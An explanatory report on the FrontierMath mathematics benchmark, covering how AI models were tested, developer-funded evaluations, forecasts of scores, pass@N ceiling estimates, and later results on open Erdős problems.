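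Search can also make a problem easier than its author intended. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. It had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

Manual runs also involve human judgement. For the Deep Think test, four Epoch evaluators entered all 350 problems into Google's Gemini app over several days. They used a short prompt and a single message per problem, and took a screenshot each time to confirm that they had selected the right mode. When the app gave no response, they tried again up to ten times, but nine problems never got a response.

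Nineteen answers were in the wrong format. Some had no Python function, for example, and others had two copies of it. Epoch gave credit for the nine that contained the correct answer, because it had asked for Python only for its own convenience. This added eight problems to Deep Think's score on Tiers 1–3 and one to its score on Tier 4.

The decision was reasonable, but the record depended on it. Without those eight problems, Deep Think would have scored about 26%, a point below GPT-5 at high effort, instead of 29%. On Tier 4, it would have solved four problems instead of five.

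### Failed requests

Connection errors slightly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's scores and affected other models too. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 of its 290 problems to them in June 2025. At its 10% success rate, it would have solved about two of those, which would have raised its score by less than one percentage point.

xAI's Grok 4 had errors on 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and solved only one of the others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, errors were so common that Epoch drew a random sample of 100 base problems and retried them until they all finished. That removed the downward bias, but it made the score less precise.

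These estimates assume that failures occur at random. If a model times out mainly on the problems that take it longest, the loss could be larger or smaller than estimated.

### The AI co-mathematician

Test conditions differed most for the AI co-mathematician, which Google built to help mathematicians with research. Tech Jack Solutions found no independent evaluation behind the system's 48% score on Tier 4, but *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes one. Epoch staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test. If that account is correct, 48% is the highest Tier 4 score on v1 from any test that Epoch ran.

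The system is a group of AI agents. A coordinator divides the work among several lines of investigation, and other agents search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review the results. For the benchmark, Google removed the opening conversation with the user and gave the system the single goal of solving the problem. It had up to 48 hours per problem and, unlike a model in a standard run, no limit on tokens.

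Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind most of the agents, scored 19% by itself. The 29-point gap is about three times its standard error, so the system clearly improved on the model alone. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the way the agents work together, because the system also used more computing power and its proof-writing agent could call on Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoner than the base model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the system probably cost more to run than those Epoch had tested before.

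The comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% is between a single model and a research system that had two days per problem. It is a fair measure of what AI could do on these problems in May 2026, but weak evidence of whether Google's model was better than OpenAI's.

### Evaluations that developers paid for

Epoch sells evaluations to AI companies. It wrote the Deep Think report for Google and another on Grok 4 for xAI, keeping editorial control of both. xAI also paid for the FrontierMath runs and provided computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. These terms were much more open than the original OpenAI contract.

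OpenAI has helped with later tests in smaller ways. It gave Epoch free use of GPT-5 for Burnham's experiments and access to GPT-5.4 before its release.

The published reports show little sign of favouritism. In the Grok 4 report, Epoch AI called some of xAI's performance charts misleading because xAI had let the model write code in competitions meant to be solved by hand. It also reported that Grok 4 answered only one Tier 4 problem correctly. In the Deep Think report, a mathematician found that the model cited papers that did not exist, or did not contain the results it claimed, on six of his eight test problems.

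## What was expected, and what happened

The mathematicians who saw FrontierMath at its launch expected it to remain difficult for AI. Terence Tao thought the hardest problems would be beyond AI for several years, and that in the near term AI could only assist a human semi-expert. He recalls a general feeling that the benchmark would be safe for years and that no model would score above 5%.

Scores passed 5% within six weeks of FrontierMath's launch, when OpenAI announced its own result for o3 in December 2024. By March 2025, o3-mini had also passed 5% in a test by Epoch. Tier 4 is the fairest test of Tao's view because he was talking about the hardest problems. In March 2026, 16 months after the launch, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the Tier 4 problems with no human partner.

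When Epoch added Tier 4 in mid-2025, it suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved for decades. Little more than a year later, in September 2026, an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last one. Epoch had by then removed seven faulty problems from the tier, so the result covers the remaining 43.

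### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The survey had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), and 353 of them forecast what the best FrontierMath score would be by 31 December 2025 (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*). Their median forecast was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The outcome came from Epoch's own evaluations, so the December 2025 record for GPT-5.2 was an Epoch result.

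The overall forecast was accurate partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were somewhat too high. OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open, and forecasts jumped. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 too high after it, which puts the two medians near 11% and 51%. (Epoch AI gives these gaps as percentages, but only percentage points fit the remark by Binksmith and colleagues that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median.)

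Respondents judged their own uncertainty well. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 76.5% of the 132 valid ranges did contain it.

In May 2025 the Epoch researcher who wrote the review expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, which turned out to be too high a forecast. The researcher still thinks a forecast of 75% was not unreasonable at the time, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level and models were expected to solve most of those soon. In hindsight the researcher saw two mistakes. One was to assume that the tiers cleanly separate the problems models can solve from those they can't. They don't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The other mistake was to read too much into o3's sudden jump.

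Prediction markets were too high and then too low. The first version of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had a top bracket of 30% to 100%, and traders came to give that bracket an 89% chance. Manifold then opened a version with finer brackets. The February prices below come from a small edition with cash prizes and 14 traders, and the October prices from the main market:

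| Best score by end of 2025 | Chance, Manifold, February 2025 | Chance, Manifold, late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% (the outcome) | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

In February, traders gave a 59% chance to a score above 50%. By late October, when Epoch's record was 29%, they gave a 73% chance to a score below 40%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 38% the next month, and GPT-5.2 passed 40% the month after. The estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was closer, at 42.4%, but only 22 forecasters contributed to it.

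Traders also argued about whose scores counted. One said the first version of the market had already paid out on its top bracket because OpenAI had reported a score of 32% for o3-mini. At that point, no model had passed 30% in a test run by Epoch.

Traders on Manifold correctly favored a Tier 4 record between 10% and 20% at the end of 2025, giving that range a 61% chance late in the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* confirms that Gemini 3 Pro's 19% was still the record at the end of the year. One more correct answer would have moved Gemini into the next range, and it had lost three problems to connection errors.

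### Forecasts that depend on the problem set

In a report on what AI might look like in 2030, Epoch projected that the best score on Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. The best score on v1 was 50%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on v2 in June. Epoch based the projection on v1 scores, so strictly it was too high. But faulty problems may have made 70% impossible on v1, and the best models had probably passed 70% on the corrected problems by March.

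A longer-range market has the same ambiguity. In late 2025, Manifold traders gave a 55% chance that an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2028. Fable 5 did so on v2, 18 months before the deadline. No model has come close on v1, where errors probably make such a score impossible.

### How much was within reach in October 2025

Greg Burnham's October 2025 study for Epoch AI used pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts, rather than the share it solves in a single run. He reasoned that if a model can find the right ideas for a problem even once, a later model will probably solve it reliably. The method works on FrontierMath because lucky guesses are rare.

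Earlier research on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N grows with the logarithm of N. Each doubling of the number of attempts would then add the same number of points, and with enough attempts the score would approach 100%. Burnham ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3 to see if this held, and did the same calculation for the 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent:

| Attempts | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling |
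|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 34% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points | 40% | 5.9 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points | 45% | 4.8 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points | 49% | 4.0 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points | | |

The gains shrank by about a point with each doubling of the number of attempts. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain another half point at 64 attempts and then almost nothing, so Burnham guessed that its score would level off below 50%.

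He then pooled all 127 of Epoch's runs, from every model. Together they had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Of these, 140 were solved in at least two of his six groups of runs, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one that no other run had. To estimate a ceiling, he added 7 percentage points for what GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might still gain from more attempts, and 6 for the other models. The total was 70%, on the generous assumption that none of these gains overlapped.

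Of the other 30%, Burnham attributed 10 points to faulty problems and 20 to problems beyond the models of the time. Burnham meant the 10 points as a cautious estimate, since Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and had originally estimated 7%. In 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. The 70% ceiling came from the curves and did not depend on the error rate, but faults on that scale could account for most or all of the remaining 30%.

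GPT-5's later score is the best test of the estimate, because the model stayed the same while the problems changed. It scored 55% in one run on v2, nine points more than it had reached in 32 attempts on v1. Burnham's runs used medium reasoning effort, which may explain a point or two of the gain. The rest of the gain suggests that the limit below 50% came largely from the faulty problems.

Newer models' scores are a weaker test of the 70% ceiling, which applied to the models of October 2025 on the original problems (v1). Fable 5 scored 87%, but no single run on v1 has exceeded 50%.

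With this method, it is also hard to tell a problem the model can't solve from one it rarely solves. Burnham gives the example of a ten-step problem in which the model has an even chance of getting each step right. The model would solve the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. Burnham would still count such a problem as within reach, but the model would usually fail to solve it in a few dozen runs.

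Burnham proposed interpreting later records by checking how many of the solved problems no earlier model had solved. Many new solutions would indicate greater ability, and a record with none would indicate greater reliability. By that measure, GPT-5.2 Pro's jump on Tier 4 in January 2026 reflected both. Epoch AI reports that it solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved, and four new ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's record two months later mostly reflected reliability, since only one of the 18 problems it solved was new. Epoch AI also ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten times, and the share of problems it solved at least once matched the share the Pro version had solved in a single run.

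### What a high score was expected to mean

When OpenAI announced o3's 25% score, Elliot Glazer of Epoch was shocked. He expected the model to "crush the IMO" (the International Mathematical Olympiad) and win an easy gold medal. In early 2025, a former Olympiad silver medallist argued in a LessWrong post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that he and others had read too much into the score.

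The medallist could not yet use o3, so tried the related o3-mini. As far as the medallist knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. On a Hungarian school competition, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. One problem asked whether a grasshopper could visit every positive integer exactly once while making jumps of every possible length exactly once. The model kept getting the answer wrong, though five Hungarian pupils aged about 14 or 15 had solved the problem.

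The post attributes this to the answer format. People who set contests with numerical answers find it surprisingly hard to make the problems creative. The main idea is often obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, so most of the work is calculation. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 28% of Tier 3 and 32% of the whole set, so the research-level problems were barely harder for it than the others. Epoch's own test, however, found a large difference between Tier 1 and the other tiers. If a future model scored 60%, the medallist would not know whether it had improved by the equivalent of one school year or reached the level of a researcher.

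The case was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had let o3-mini reason for far longer than the public version could. It weakened further in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Glazer had been wrong about o3, but AI reached that standard only seven months after Glazer said it had.

The worry about shortcuts was better founded. One problem author commented under the post that the problems vary greatly in how easily a solver can guess the answer. This author had worked hard to prevent guessing. Another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had written that he did not fully take in the requirement that answers be hard to guess.

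Epoch AI asked several Tier 4 authors to review solutions from GPT-5.2 Pro and its predecessors. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, found that models had solved two of his problems with valid but unintended numerical shortcuts. Ken Ono was generally favourable, but thought the written explanation lacked some rigour. Dan Romik was impressed. Joel Hass, a topologist, suggested a harder version of his problem, and the model solved that too. One author whose problem remained unsolved thought models failed on it because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

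Some solutions took less mathematics than the problem's author had planned, and a few may have rested on unproved guesses that happened to be right. Hass's harder version is evidence that this was not the general pattern. Not every shortcut is a sign of weakness, either. GPT-5.4 Pro used a forgotten 2011 preprint that made its problem easier than intended, but finding the right old paper is a normal part of research.

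A test that requires written proofs is a better check. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long, and thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system that an academic team built on it solved nine. By then the best models could clearly write proofs in addition to finding numerical answers, though the experts judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

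FrontierMath scores are harder to interpret for models further down the table. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had solved 39% of Tier 4, yet every proof from a system built on it had major errors. Ten problems are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the medallist's complaint still seems fair for middling scores.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Every FrontierMath problem in Tiers 1–4 has an answer that its author already knew. Epoch keeps a separate set of about fifty open problems, which no one had solved when it chose them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them in March 2026. By September, according to He, AI had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved another five.

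The sharpest contrast came from the problems of Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that he wanted problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

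Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models solved none. Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, had each solved 88% of Tier 4.

Part of the gap comes from Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, took 18 pages in ordinary prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom think the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

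Extra attempts with larger budgets and varied software helped only a little, bringing Astra's total to five problems after more than $220,000 of computing. It solved none of the others in 172 attempts. Most of the gap is probably due to the problems themselves. Many mathematicians had already failed to solve them, whereas a Tier 4 author has to be able to work out the answer.

Epoch AI concluded in September that AI breakthroughs of this kind were "real but still fairly uncommon", but that description was soon out of date. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The list counts solutions from anyone, at any cost, so its 25% is not comparable with Astra's 3%. Still, it shows that a low score under a $300 limit was a poor guide to what AI companies could do with their own systems a few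 weeks later.

Experts had also disagreed about AI's prospects on the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed specialists and skilled forecasters since June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists AI in scientific discovery among its first topics. In forecasts about the Millennium problems, optimists cited progress on FrontierMath and the Olympiad golds. Sceptics replied that an Olympiad problem takes an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.
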